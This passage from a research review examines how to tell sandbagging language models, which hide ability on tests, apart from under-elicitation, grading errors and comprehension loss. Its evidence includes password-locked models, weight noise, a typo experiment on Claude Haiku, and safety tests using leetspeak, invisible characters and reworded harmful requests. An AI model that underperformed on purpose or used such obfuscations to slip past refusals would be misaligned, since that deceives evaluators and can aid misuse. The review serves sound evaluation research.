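Under-elicitation is a serious alternative explanation because honest models also had considerable unused performance. Before it could train the models, the blue team tried various system prompts to see which scores would rise. The team expected prompts unrelated to the tests, such as Bible verses, to help only a sandbagging model. Many prompts helped honest models at least as much as sandbagging ones, and Cedar improved less than two of the honest models.

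The strongest method the institute tested was training on a single correct demonstration. For each test, the researchers took one transcript of a more capable model solving a problem, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and scored the model again. This recovered the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also raised the scores of some honest models. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the blue team's trusted reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles.

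Oak shows that sandbagging and ordinary improvement can both contribute to one model's gain. Training on one demonstration raised its score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, while the password recovered only 13. If the password revealed everything Oak was hiding, the other 22 points came from ordinary improvement, perhaps because the demonstration showed the model how to use its tools. An evaluator who saw only the 35-point rise would have correctly suspected sandbagging but greatly overestimated it.

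Scores at noughts and crosses rose even more, also for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. Most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one demonstration game, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

Selectivity was of limited help in identifying broad sandbagging, because gains also spread between tasks in the trusted reference model. Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, gained 17 points on hacking after training on one science transcript. The trusted model gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles after training on a coding example, the same as it gained from training on the puzzles themselves. Oak, which underperformed only on the hacking challenges, did not improve on them at all after training on other tasks.

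A rise in performance after noise or training does not reveal its cause, so it does not show whether test recognition fell. The cause may not matter much to a developer who wants to know what a model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove underperformance of either sort.

The two explanations predict different results when the researcher varies the motive. An under-elicited model should improve by about the same amount whether high scores bring punishment or reward, provided that it has room to improve in both conditions. Because the Mistral Large experiment includes this comparison, it is more informative than one would expect from only 30 problems. The password-locked models allow no such comparison because they had no incentive that a researcher could remove.

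### Rises towards chance

A score that starts below chance can also rise without the model recovering any knowledge. A model has to know something to do much worse than chance on a multiple-choice test. Psychologists use this to catch people who fake memory loss. A patient with no memory of a list should still get about half the answers right on a two-choice test, so one who gets 20% right must be recognising the correct answers and avoiding them.

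In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the same reasoning would expose sandbagging models. He told three small models to underperform on 2,000 ten-option questions from four subjects, where random guessing scores 10%. None scored significantly below chance in any subject. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it, but largely by favouring certain letters, answering E or F 58% of the time.

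Two models did score below chance when Cacioli instead asked for the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's to 3%. If noise had then made Qwen's choices random, its score would have risen from 2.4% to 10%. The improvement ratio would have been above 4, larger than all but two in the table, even though the noise would have destroyed the model's knowledge instead of revealing it.

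The largest ratio that Tice and colleagues report is 10.29, for Phi-3-medium on AI2. Since no score can exceed 100%, the baseline must have been below 10%. The questions mostly have four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The ratio could reflect a rise from 9% to 93%, which would show that noise had uncovered almost complete knowledge of grade-school science. It could equally reflect a rise from 2.4% to 25%, which would show that noise had made the model guess. A report needs to give the raw scores and the chance level beside the ratio so that readers can tell these cases apart.

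#### When a model favours one letter

Llama-3-8B's tendency to choose option E creates a less obvious version of the same problem. Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) presented the options in their original order and in a rotated order. If the model had been avoiding correct answers, its choices should have moved with them, but it chose E for 51% of the questions before rotation and 50% after. With the options rotated, its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A.

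The effect was clearer in the totals than on individual questions. The model gave the same letter before and after rotation only 37% of the time, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that it was following position. It seems to have favoured a cluster of middle letters without settling on one for each question. Only one of the three models complied with the instruction, so other models may sandbag in other ways.

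A model that always picks the same letter scores the share of questions for which that letter is correct. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions and C is correct for 18 of them, so a model that always answers C scores 18%. When the options are ordered randomly, any given letter has about a one in fifteen chance of being correct for 18 or fewer questions. If noise makes the model guess at random instead, it will average 25%, which is 1.39 times its original score.

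Taking the best of many runs inflates the ratio further. Random guesses on 100 such questions have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so the best of 100 guessing runs will score around 36%. This raises the ratio to 2, even though the model has not used any knowledge in either condition. An evaluator who only required the noisy score to exceed 25% would accept it as recovered ability.

A fair baseline is therefore the best score from an equal number of guessing runs, which can be simulated in seconds. Rotating the options so that every letter is correct equally often also helps. A model that always chose C would then score exactly at chance, and breaking that habit would not raise its expected score.

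Cacioli added no noise in either study, so it is unknown whether noise breaks a preference for one letter. In his data, Llama-3-8B scored 21.7% with the sandbagging instruction and the original option order, compared with 38.0% without the instruction. Guessing would score 10%, so scattering the answers at random would have lowered the overall score rather than raised it. The risk is greatest for models that follow the instruction more completely, as Phi-3-medium did.

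Guessing earns almost nothing on GSM8K, so Llama-8B's 1.80, DeepSeek-7B's 5.00 and Mistral Large's 1.52 on that test cannot be rises towards chance. These results are the best evidence that noise in the weights can recover hidden ability. Llama-8B's result could still reflect a change of format, because the honest and sandbagging prompts asked for the final answer in different formats, and a change of format can raise a score, as it did for the Haiku models in coding.

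### From weights to prompts

None of these studies added typos to the questions put to a sandbagging model, and no direct test appears to have been published. The studies show that adding noise to a sandbagging model's weights can raise its score, but not that typos would, because typos change the model's input rather than its weights.

Weight noise changes the model but leaves every sign of a test in place. When Mistral Large stopped mentioning the developers' note, it might have stopped recognising that its answers had consequences, recognised this but failed to act on it, or simply written less before answering. Tice and colleagues did not measure test recognition, so we cannot tell from their result which of these occurred. Typos instead change what the model reads, so they can raise a sandbagging model's score only if the altered words, or the impression they give, were part of the reason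 for underperforming.

A few experiments changed the prompts of underperforming models, though not by adding typos. In a practice round before the main contest, the blue team gave one sandbagging model a system prompt describing it as helpful, harmless and honest. Its GPQA Diamond score rose by 10%, but the gain did not reliably recur. The same prompt reliably raised another sandbagging model's coding score without affecting that of the original model the red team had built it from. Translating the question instructions into Mandarin, which changes every word but keeps the meaning, had no consistent effect.

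Mistral Large's system prompt asked it to think about the consequences of its actions and added, in brackets, that its answers were being monitored. When Tice and colleagues removed the remark about monitoring, the model returned to full performance. The prompt still said that the developers were testing its capabilities, so the model almost certainly still recognised the test. A few words can evidently determine whether a model sandbags, even when test recognition probably stays the same.

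Comprehension loss lowers scores when the model cannot follow the question. But if typos garble the developers' note, the remark about monitoring, or an explicit instruction to sandbag, the model may not understand its reason for underperforming, and its score would then rise. Researchers should therefore add noise to the question and to the surrounding text in separate conditions. If the score rises when only the question is noisy, a misread instruction cannot be the cause.

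Honest models might also improve slightly under noisy prompts, for a reason unrelated to motives. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put harmless sentences in front of questions, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about visitors to a palace. Across 16 models and six benchmarks, the answers that shifted most were more often wrong. If noise mostly changes wrong answers, it could correct more mistakes than it causes.

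Noise could raise a model's score if it makes the model redo a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and noise makes it redo 30% of its wrong answers (12) and 5% of its right ones (3). If a third of the redone answers are correct, the model gains 4 and loses 2, for a score of 62. This effect could account for a small rise at low typo rates, but heavier typos would soon outweigh it, as they did on most of the benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used.

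A direct test of the argument needs a model that underperforms because it infers from the style of the question that someone is testing it. Password-locked models would make poor subjects, because a more natural-looking prompt would still lack the password. Mistral Large with its two notes would be a better starting point, since a researcher could add typos to the maths problems and compare the change under each incentive. However, the model would still read about the test in its system prompt, regardless of any typos in the problems.

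## Claude Haiku's higher coding score with typos

The Haiku models' higher coding scores with typos came from a change in layout. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, grew out of an interest in test recognition. Until the researchers' last check, the evidence fitted the pattern expected when a model stops sandbagging.

### The rise and three checks

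The researchers added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Inspect Evals' *BigCodeBench*, the documentation for one version of the benchmark, gives the example of a function that makes up ages for a company's employees and returns the mean, median and mode for one department. A program grades each answer by running the model's code against a set of tests.

The researchers used typo rates of up to 16%. The rate seems to be per character rather than per word, because at 16% the post's sample text has errors in 12 of its 24 words. People make typos at a rate of about 3%, according to the post, and models mostly performed well in that range. The researchers switched off extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons before it replies, so any extra written reasoning had to be in the reply.

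At the 16% rate, the accuracy of Claude Opus, the larger model, fell by 9%. The accuracy of the smaller Haiku rose by 22%.

The researchers first suspected that Haiku was trying harder, because psychologists have reported that people remember a text better when its font is hard to read. They used reply length as a rough measure of effort. Replies from both Haiku and Opus got shorter as the typo rate rose, so extra effort was an unlikely cause.

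Next they checked whether typos help small models in general. Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 both improved, but small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families did not, so typos had not made the tasks easier for every model.

Finally, they tried two other benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and GPQA Diamond. Both were fairly hard for Haiku without typos, so its scores had room to rise, but they fell on both. If the fall on GPQA Diamond was small, it may not mean much, since the test has only 198 questions. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average score on it ranged from 74% to 80% under different prompts and settings, and that these differences were not statistically significant.

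The change in Haiku's performance was both selective and upward. Its raw score rose on one task, which comprehension loss cannot explain, and fell on two control tasks. None of the checks was evidence against sandbagging, because a model that stops sandbagging does not have to write more, and two models from the same developer could share a tendency to sandbag that other companies' models lack. They might also underperform only on coding.

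The choice of task should have raised some doubt, though, because calculating the average age of a department is not a dangerous skill. The expert-level science questions in GPQA Diamond are closer to the knowledge that a model might hide, yet Haiku did worse on them with typos.

### Several blocks of code, one of them graded

In the logged replies, Haiku and Opus often answered one task with several separate blocks of code. As the typo rate rose, Haiku switched from several blocks to a single one in about 20% of cases. The grading program read only the last block, so it missed correct solutions in earlier blocks. When the researchers graded every block, Haiku's accuracy no longer rose with typos.

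This explanation also fits the earlier checks. Replies with fewer blocks tend to be shorter, and putting code in one place does not raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond. The explanation is hard to reconcile with sandbagging, because a model that wanted to hide its programming ability would not write a working solution and then add another block after it.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model answers 100 tasks, and half of its replies contain correct code, whether they have one code block or several. Without typos, 40 replies have one block and 60 have several. When a reply with several blocks contains a correct solution, the last block contains it only one time in five. Typos cause 20 of the 60 replies to have one block instead of several, and make 5 otherwise correct solutions wrong.

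| | Without typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with one block | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, correct | 20 | 27 |
| Replies with several blocks | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, correct in some block | 30 | 18 |
| Of these, correct in the last block | 6 | 4 |
| Score if the grader reads the last block | 26 | 31 |
| Score if the grader reads every block | 50 | 45 |

The reported score rises by 5 points even though the model's programming gets 5 points worse. The kind of improvement ratio used in the weight-noise experiments would be 31/26, or 1.19.

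More generally, let p be the share of replies that contain correct code, s the share with a single block, and h the chance that a correct solution in a longer reply is in the last block. If p is the same for both layouts, then:

score = p × [s + (1 − s) × h]

In the example, the part in square brackets grows from 0.52 to 0.68 when typos change the layout. The score therefore rises unless p falls below about 0.38, so the format change can hide a comprehension loss that removes almost a quarter of the model's original accuracy.

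By the formula, a format change in 20% of replies can add at most 20 points, so the 22% rise is probably relative to Haiku's original score. According to the post, changing the grader alone took Haiku from 31% to 53%. If 31% was its score without typos, a relative rise of 22% would bring it to about 38%, a gain of 7 points. That would require about a third of the replies that changed format to go from failing to passing, plus a few more to offset solutions that the typos spoiled. This is plausible for a model that writes correct code about half the time.

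Grading every block and accepting any correct one is also biased, because it gives a reply with several blocks several tries. If two independent attempts are each right 40% of the time, at least one will be correct 64% of the time. Haiku wrote more blocks without typos, so this rule favours the clean prompts and could hide a small real improvement with typos. The official BigCodeBench grader takes the longest block that is valid Python, which avoids extra tries and does not depend on the order of the blocks. The researchers could not use it because they had to insert typos, so they built their own grader.

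The post is also an informal report on one benchmark, and its largest effect came at a typo rate about five times the human rate. It shows that a format change can produce the expected pattern, but not how often this happens or why typos made Haiku write fewer blocks. Haiku may have become less likely to recognise a test. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* found that test-like wording made another model write longer reasoning, so a prompt that looks less like a test might get a shorter and simpler reply. The typo experiment did not measure test recognition. Its regrading shows that Haiku had not been hiding its ability, but Haiku may still have taken the noisy prompts for real use.

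### Why grading errors can look selective

Other graders have similar weaknesses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) graded the same saved answers by Qwen3-8B to 1,319 school maths problems in three ways. Accuracy was 90.4% when the grader took the last number in the answer, 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.6% when it looked for certain phrases or an equals sign.

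A poor grader can create a false rise if noise changes how often the model uses a layout that the grader can parse. If the grader instead misses the same share of correct answers in both conditions, both scores are too low but their order is still right.

Such changes are likely to affect some models and tasks more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compared 36 models, found that output format depends heavily on model family, model size and task type. On multiple-choice tests, rigid answer matching moved Qwen-3 32B down 18 places in the ranking and Gemma-3 4B up 6. A grading error that appears in one family on one benchmark, as with Haiku, is therefore unsurprising.

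Cybersecurity tests need particular care because a model might have a reason to sandbag on them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.3% when the grader required an exact match and 80.0% when the answer only had to begin correctly. If typos led that model to omit a few words after its answer, its exact-match score could rise hugely, as if it had stopped hiding a skill.

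A statistically significant difference can still come from a grading error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) asked models to put their final choice on a separate line, but its grader took the last option mentioned anywhere in the reply, so it often misread replies that gave an answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one test, this gave a newly trained model a false advantage of 29.8 points, 18 standard deviations from zero. The advantage disappeared when the grader read the requested line. Haiku and Opus wrote less when prompts had typos, so a grader that penalises long explanations could also favour noisy prompts.

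More capable models still make formatting errors. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistic puzzle contest, better parsing of the same answers raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1. Scores for answers already in the right format did not change.

It is less clear how much of models' general sensitivity to wording comes from grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under a standard automatic method. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. This comparison overstates the effect of grading alone, because the two methods also obtained answers differently. For multiple-choice questions, the standard method compared the probabilities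 Gemma assigned to each option instead of using its written answers.

Some of the sensitivity was real. When human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates, the answers were all correct or all incorrect for only 52% of the questions. Better grading will remove false changes, but a model's answers to hard questions may still depend on the wording.

### Checking an unexpected rise

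A researcher who sees a score rise under noise should save all the replies and then do three things before considering test recognition.

1. Read the replies that changed from failing to passing, side by side with the clean versions.
2. Grade the same replies again with a different extraction rule.
3. Compare the format of the clean and noisy replies.

Reading the newly passing replies need not take long. If a grading error accounts for at least half of them, the chance that ten chosen at random include no example is at most 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Reading them can also reveal problems that the researcher had not thought to count. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic engineer saw a new model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test. The transcripts showed that the new model tended to limit the number of rows its database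 queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. Much of the gain disappeared when he repaired the fault.

Researchers should read some of the failing replies in both conditions as well as the newly passing ones, because a grader can reject good answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Fixing this and other faults, and giving the model less restrictive software, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%.

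For the second grading, it is best to use a rule with a different bias and to fix it in advance, so that a researcher can't keep trying rules until an unwelcome rise disappears. In the invented example, reading the last block gives a change of +5 points and reading every block gives −5, so the sign depends on the grader and the result is not evidence for or against sandbagging. If the rise is about the same under several sensible rules, format is unlikely to explain it. For written answers, the second grader could be another language model whose judgements people have checked. It should be given the clean version of the question, since typos might confuse it too.

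Comparing formats means counting the features that the grader depends on, such as the number of code blocks, the length of the reply and the share of replies from which the grader can extract an answer. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) publishes this share beside each accuracy score, so that readers can distinguish wrong answers from answers the grader could not extract. The precaution was justified because an earlier grader had once extracted the letter W from a reply to a multiple-choice question with no option W.

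Regrading every reply keeps the set of tasks the same with and without typos. Comparing only the replies that have a single block would be simpler, but it can mislead if the model formats its answers to easy and hard tasks differently. Suppose that without typos Haiku wrote one block mainly for easy tasks, and that with typos it also did so for harder ones. Accuracy among single-block replies would then fall even if the model solved the same tasks as before.

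Another option is to tell the model in the prompt how the grader will read its answer. This should make the format more consistent, but according to the post on Haiku, it may also encourage test recognition. In a study meant to reduce test recognition, it is safer to leave the prompt alone and correct the grading afterwards.

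## Harmful requests in altered spelling and wording

The Haiku models' false gain came from a grader that missed correct answers. Tests with harmful requests have a different weakness, which is that many safety scores don't distinguish a model that refuses from one that gives no harmful help because it misunderstood the request. Noise worsens this problem by making misunderstandings more common.

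### Four outcomes

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) separated refusals from misunderstandings in five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A language model wrote 300 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, fraud and harassment. A program converted each into six altered forms, and testing the five models on all seven versions produced 10,500 responses.

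One form, leetspeak, replaces letters with digits, so "step-by-step" becomes "573p-by-573p". Others add emojis, insert invisible characters, or replace letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. A hybrid form combines several of these changes. The last form encodes the whole request as a string that people cannot read, so it does not count as input noise. Maddula did not check whether people could read the other forms.

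Each response went into one of four categories:

- Harmful compliance, even if the response starts with a warning.
- Safe response, in which the model understands the request but gives no usable help.
- Comprehension failure, such as answering a different question, taking the request for a harmless one, or calling it unreadable.
- Indeterminate, for a response too empty or garbled to classify.

A simple rule classified short refusals as safe responses, and a large language model given the original request classified the rest. The table shows the percentage of responses in the first three categories across all five models.

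| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 |
| Emojis | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 |
| Invisible characters | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 |
| Leetspeak | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 |
| Hybrid | 2.4 | 62.4 | 34.5 |
| Encoded text | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 |

Leetspeak almost eliminated harmful compliance, but in more than a third of the responses to it, the model had misunderstood the prompt. In one, Mistral read "573p-by-573p" ("step-by-step") as a request for an image of 573 by 573 pixels. It answered an encoded request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*.

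Every altered prompt has a plain original, so Maddula could track each request across forms. The models complied with the plain request in 343 cases. In leetspeak, the same cases produced 242 comprehension failures, 67 safe responses, 26 harmful responses and 8 indeterminate ones.

A score with only two outcomes, compliance and refusal, would count those 242 misunderstandings as refusals. The share of safe behaviour would then rise from 77.1% for plain text to 97.6% for leetspeak, which looks like a large gain in safety. Counting only the safe responses would suggest the opposite, because their share fell from 76.9% to 60.4%. The four categories show that many of the responses reveal little about safety, because the model did not understand the request.

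The indeterminate category is small, but it helps prevent a similar mistake. Maddula also tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which returned no text for any of the 300 encoded prompts. Under a two-way score, the model would have appeared perfectly safe. When Maddula reran 46 prompts from the affected part of the run without a limit on generation, every reply contained text, so the settings probably caused the empty replies. Maddula excluded the model from the main results.

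The comprehension-failure label is not fully reliable. One person labelled 150 responses without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed with those labels on 93 of the 100 that were randomly sampled. But on leetspeak, hybrid and encoded prompts, this person confirmed only 19 of 29 comprehension failures. Of the other ten, six were safe responses and two were harmful compliance. If the same proportions held for the 242 responses, about 159 would be real comprehension failures, and the number of safe responses would rise from 67 to about 117. Misunderstanding would still be the most common outcome, but by a smaller margin.

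The rate of harmful compliance could change more. If two in 29 of the 547 comprehension failures on leetspeak were actually harmful compliance, that would add about 38 responses and double the rate from 2.4% to about 5%. Two cases are too few for a good estimate, but they show that measuring a rare outcome requires checking for misclassified cases in the larger category it can be confused with.

A model might give a safe response such as "I can't help with that" because it understood the request, or because it refuses any text it cannot read. Gemma 2 gave safe responses to 83% of the encoded prompts, and it is unclear how many of those prompts it had decoded.

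### Safer behaviour without confusion

Adding invisible characters to harmful requests lowered compliance by 5.67 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 7.2). The models still understood nearly every request, and comprehension failure rose by only 0.4 points, so it cannot explain the change. Reduced test recognition is also a poor explanation, because a model that behaves well because it recognises a test should become less safe when it no longer does.

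The noise may have made the model more likely to recognise a test. Researchers who study attacks on models often disguise harmful requests with odd characters, and some of their published prompts may have ended up in later models' training data. A model could have learned that a blunt harmful request with hidden characters usually comes from a safety test. If it behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, it would then refuse more often, with no sign of confusion. It might also refuse more if it took the characters as a sign that the writer was trying to get past a filter, even if it didn't suspect a test.

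If noise can raise test recognition, it can also mislead researchers in other experiments. If typos made a sandbagging model more likely to recognise a test, it would score lower on dangerous-capability questions, and a researcher could easily mistake this for comprehension loss. If typos made a prompt look less like an exam but more like a test of robustness, the two effects could cancel and leave behaviour unchanged.

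The results for individual models make this explanation less likely for invisible characters. The table gives each model's harmful compliance rate as a percentage. In the two middle columns, Maddula also put the request inside a question frame, which the plain and look-alike versions lacked.

| Model | Plain text | Emojis, with frame | Invisible characters, with frame | Look-alike letters, no frame |
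|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 98.7 | 82.3 | 58.7 |

Both Gemma models almost stopped complying with harmful requests in the two forms with the frame. Their compliance hardly changed with look-alike letters, which disrupt much more of the text but still left nearly all of the requests understandable to them. The frame therefore explains the Gemma results better than the unusual characters do.

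With Mistral, by contrast, look-alike letters lowered harmful compliance by 32 points, and safe responses rose by at least 12 points. But the plain requests are already blunt enough to look like a safety test, and Mistral helped with 91% of them. The appearance of a test evidently did not make it behave safely, so greater test recognition is unlikely to explain the increase in refusals.

Two more sets of prompts would help to settle the question. Plain requests inside the frame would show the frame's effect without odd characters. Harmless requests in all seven forms would show how much usefulness the models lose from the change in form alone. Maddula tested no harmless requests, so there is no control for calculating a difference in differences, and general difficulty with strange text could explain an unknown part of each result.

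Each model also answered each prompt only once, at settings that let its answers vary. This is a particular problem when tracing individual requests. If the models had answered the plain requests a second time, they would have refused some of the 343 that received harmful responses, so the altered text did not cause every change from harmful to safe. With invisible characters, 102 of the 343 became safe, but 18 requests that had not received harmful help now did. The net fall of 85 does not have this bias. Chance also cannot explain the 242 comprehension failures in leetspeak, since the models misunderstood only 4 of 1,500 plain prompts.

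The models were also small, ran in a compressed form that may have made strange text harder to read, and in three cases had to answer in 75 words. Larger models may recognise tests more readily and misread text less often.

### Keeping only the requests a model understood

Researchers can control for comprehension failures by testing comprehension separately, then comparing behaviour only on the requests that the model understood. Two studies of translated requests included a comprehension test. Translation differs from input noise, but both change a request's surface form and leave its meaning largely intact.

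In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) divided 190 harmful requests into two parts and translated one part or the other into Chinese or Spanish. Refusal rates for the two versions differed by about 5.3 percentage points in three of the four comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, but none of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In separate queries, they then asked Gemini to state what each prompt was asking for, and it correctly identified both parts in 70.4% of 2,693 prompts. Among requests that Gemini had understood in both versions, the difference in its refusal rates fell from 5.3 to 4.6 points for Spanish and rose from 5.3 to 6.0 for Chinese. Misunderstanding therefore does not seem to be the main cause of these differences. In an earlier pilot, however, a similar restriction roughly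 halved an effect on unsafe answers, from 7.2 to 3.8 points.

Zhou and colleagues scored refusal and unsafe help as separate labels, because a response can include both or neither. They treated empty replies as missing. Counting ten empty replies as non-refusals would have inflated the main differences by 1.0 and 1.5 points. They also tested 50 harmless requests, too few to show whether the effect was specific to harmful ones.

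Comprehension mattered much more in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026). Ten models received harmful requests in seven languages, along with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. In a separate test without the tool, the models summarised each request's goal in English. The four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified 99.2% of the goals in English requests, but only 10.0 to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, languages with little text on the web.

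After fetching the page, these four models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in the four low-resource languages. Refusals stayed at about a quarter of the answers, while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The researchers also compared the same requests in English and in translation, excluding those about copyright. On requests the models had understood in translation, the rate of harmful answers stayed roughly level (67.9% in English and 71.0% in translation). On requests they had not understood, it fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. The small models looked safer in these languages mainly because they were less able to follow the request.

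#### Why the restriction can mislead

Noise and translation change which requests a model understands, so keeping only the understood requests means selecting on something the manipulation has affected. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Zhou and colleagues therefore used this restricted comparison only as a check on their main result.

Excluding comprehension failures and indeterminate responses can make models seem to become safer under leetspeak than they do. If both are excluded from Maddula's data, harmful compliance makes up 22.9% of the remaining responses to plain text and 3.8% of those to leetspeak. About two thirds of this drop comes from a change in which models' responses remain. Mistral, which had produced most of the harmful compliance, misunderstood 84% of the leetspeak prompts, so it supplies 20% of the remaining responses to plain text but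 at most 5% of those to leetspeak. Even if every model had kept its plain-text rate of harmful compliance, this change would have lowered the overall rate to about 10%.

Comparing each model with itself on the same requests in both versions avoids this error, but the understood requests may still not be typical. They may be shorter or blunter than the rest, and a model may refuse blunt requests more firmly. In the data from Nawal and colleagues, the two groups of requests already differed by about 4 points in English, before translation. A result for the understood requests may therefore not hold for the others.

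The comprehension label can also depend on the behaviour under study. If comprehension is judged only from the response, a short refusal counts as understanding, while a muddled attempt to help counts as a failure to understand. Excluding these failures removes more attempts to help than refusals, so the remaining responses look safer than they should. A separate comprehension question avoids this bias, but a model may put more effort into deciphering a prompt when asked to explain it than when asked to carry it out.

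The safest course is to report all four outcomes for every request first, then the paired comparison on understood requests as a check. If the two agree, comprehension loss is unlikely to be the main cause of the behaviour change. If they disagree, the result for understood requests should not simply replace the result for all requests.

#### Understanding the task but missing the harm

A model can also understand only part of a request. Nawal and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless requests to summarise the same web pages. Four closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests before translation into Igbo and 73.3% after. For harmless requests, the share stayed at about 95%. The difference in differences is about +34 points, a selective change towards riskier behaviour.

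Tool use on harmless requests started at 95.5%, so the limited room for a rise could have hidden a general increase in readiness to use the tool. The odds of tool use on harmful requests rose by a factor of about 4.3 with translation. The same factor would have raised the share for harmless requests to about 99%, but it was 95.3%. The change therefore seems to be selective.

These models may have understood that the user wanted a page fetched, but not always why the request was harmful. Outside the smallest group, models recovered between 60.1% and 94.7% of the goals in the four low-resource languages, so some missed many of them. Models normally comply with fewer harmful requests when they understand them less well, but compliance can rise if the harm is harder to understand than the task. The study did not measure test recognition, so it cannot rule out that the translated requests also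 seemed less like tests to the models.

### Refusal that depends on wording

A model may fully understand a harmful request and still not refuse it, because refusal depends partly on the wording. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) started with 100 harmful requests written as commands and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other sentence forms while keeping the meaning. They tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and its score was the share of prompts that got harmful help at least once.

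Every model gave harmful help more often for at least one of the other forms than for commands. For the most vulnerable form, the increase ranged from 15 to 71 percentage points across models. Measuring harmful help over ten attempts makes differences look large. If the chance of harmful help on a single attempt rises from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one harmful response in ten independent attempts rises from about 10% to 65%. In a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the increase was 60 points over ten attempts but 24 when the model gave only its most likely answer, which is still a large effect for a change that doesn't alter the request's meaning.

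The models' internal recognition of harm seemed to change much less. Klerings and colleagues trained a probe on commands alone to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it to the other forms. Its accuracy stayed at around 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is fair evidence that the models still represented the harm. But a probe with 70% accuracy is not very sensitive, and each held-out set had only about 60 prompts, so the test could have missed a modest loss of recognition.

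Steering gave more direct evidence that sentence form affects refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found an activation feature that was stronger for commands than for other sentence forms. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request it had previously answered in the other forms. Three random features, added at the same strength, produced refusals in 18% of cases on average. When the researchers weakened the command feature, the model gave harmful help with only 8% of the commands, so sentence form is one of several influences on refusal.

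The likely cause is the training data. In three public datasets used to train models to follow instructions, between 59% and 87% of prompts ended in a command rather than a question, depending on the dataset and training stage. When Klerings and colleagues trained a Llama model with safety examples written only as commands, its rate of harmful help was 0% for commands and 85% for the most vulnerable form. With safety examples in varied forms, the rate fell to 8% for that form but rose to 23% for commands. Refusal had evidently depended partly on familiar wording.

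#### Single words

Individual words can have a similar influence. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added an unrelated word associated with harm to prompts that eight open models had previously answered. Refusal rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3.5-4B, the model they studied most closely, refused more often even on prompts where it could identify the stray word in a separate conversation.

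The effect also occurred with words that belonged in the request. The researchers took harmless prompts that a model had wrongly refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word with little influence changed refusals by at most 2 points, so editing alone did not cause the effect.

Zhang and colleagues traced the effect to a direction in each model's activations just before it starts to reply. Adding more of this direction steadily raised refusal, and subtracting it lowered refusal. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by no more than 2 points. In Qwen3.5-4B, most of the effect arose in late layers, after the model had processed the word. How a model processes a word may therefore be partly separate from how that word affects refusal, so noise could affect one more than the other.

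Replacing an influential word in harmful prompts lowered refusal by 0.08 to 0.23, but the measured harmfulness of the responses rose by at most 0.04. An experiment with typos that reports only a fall in refusals could therefore greatly overstate the increase in harmful help.

#### How noise could produce the same pattern

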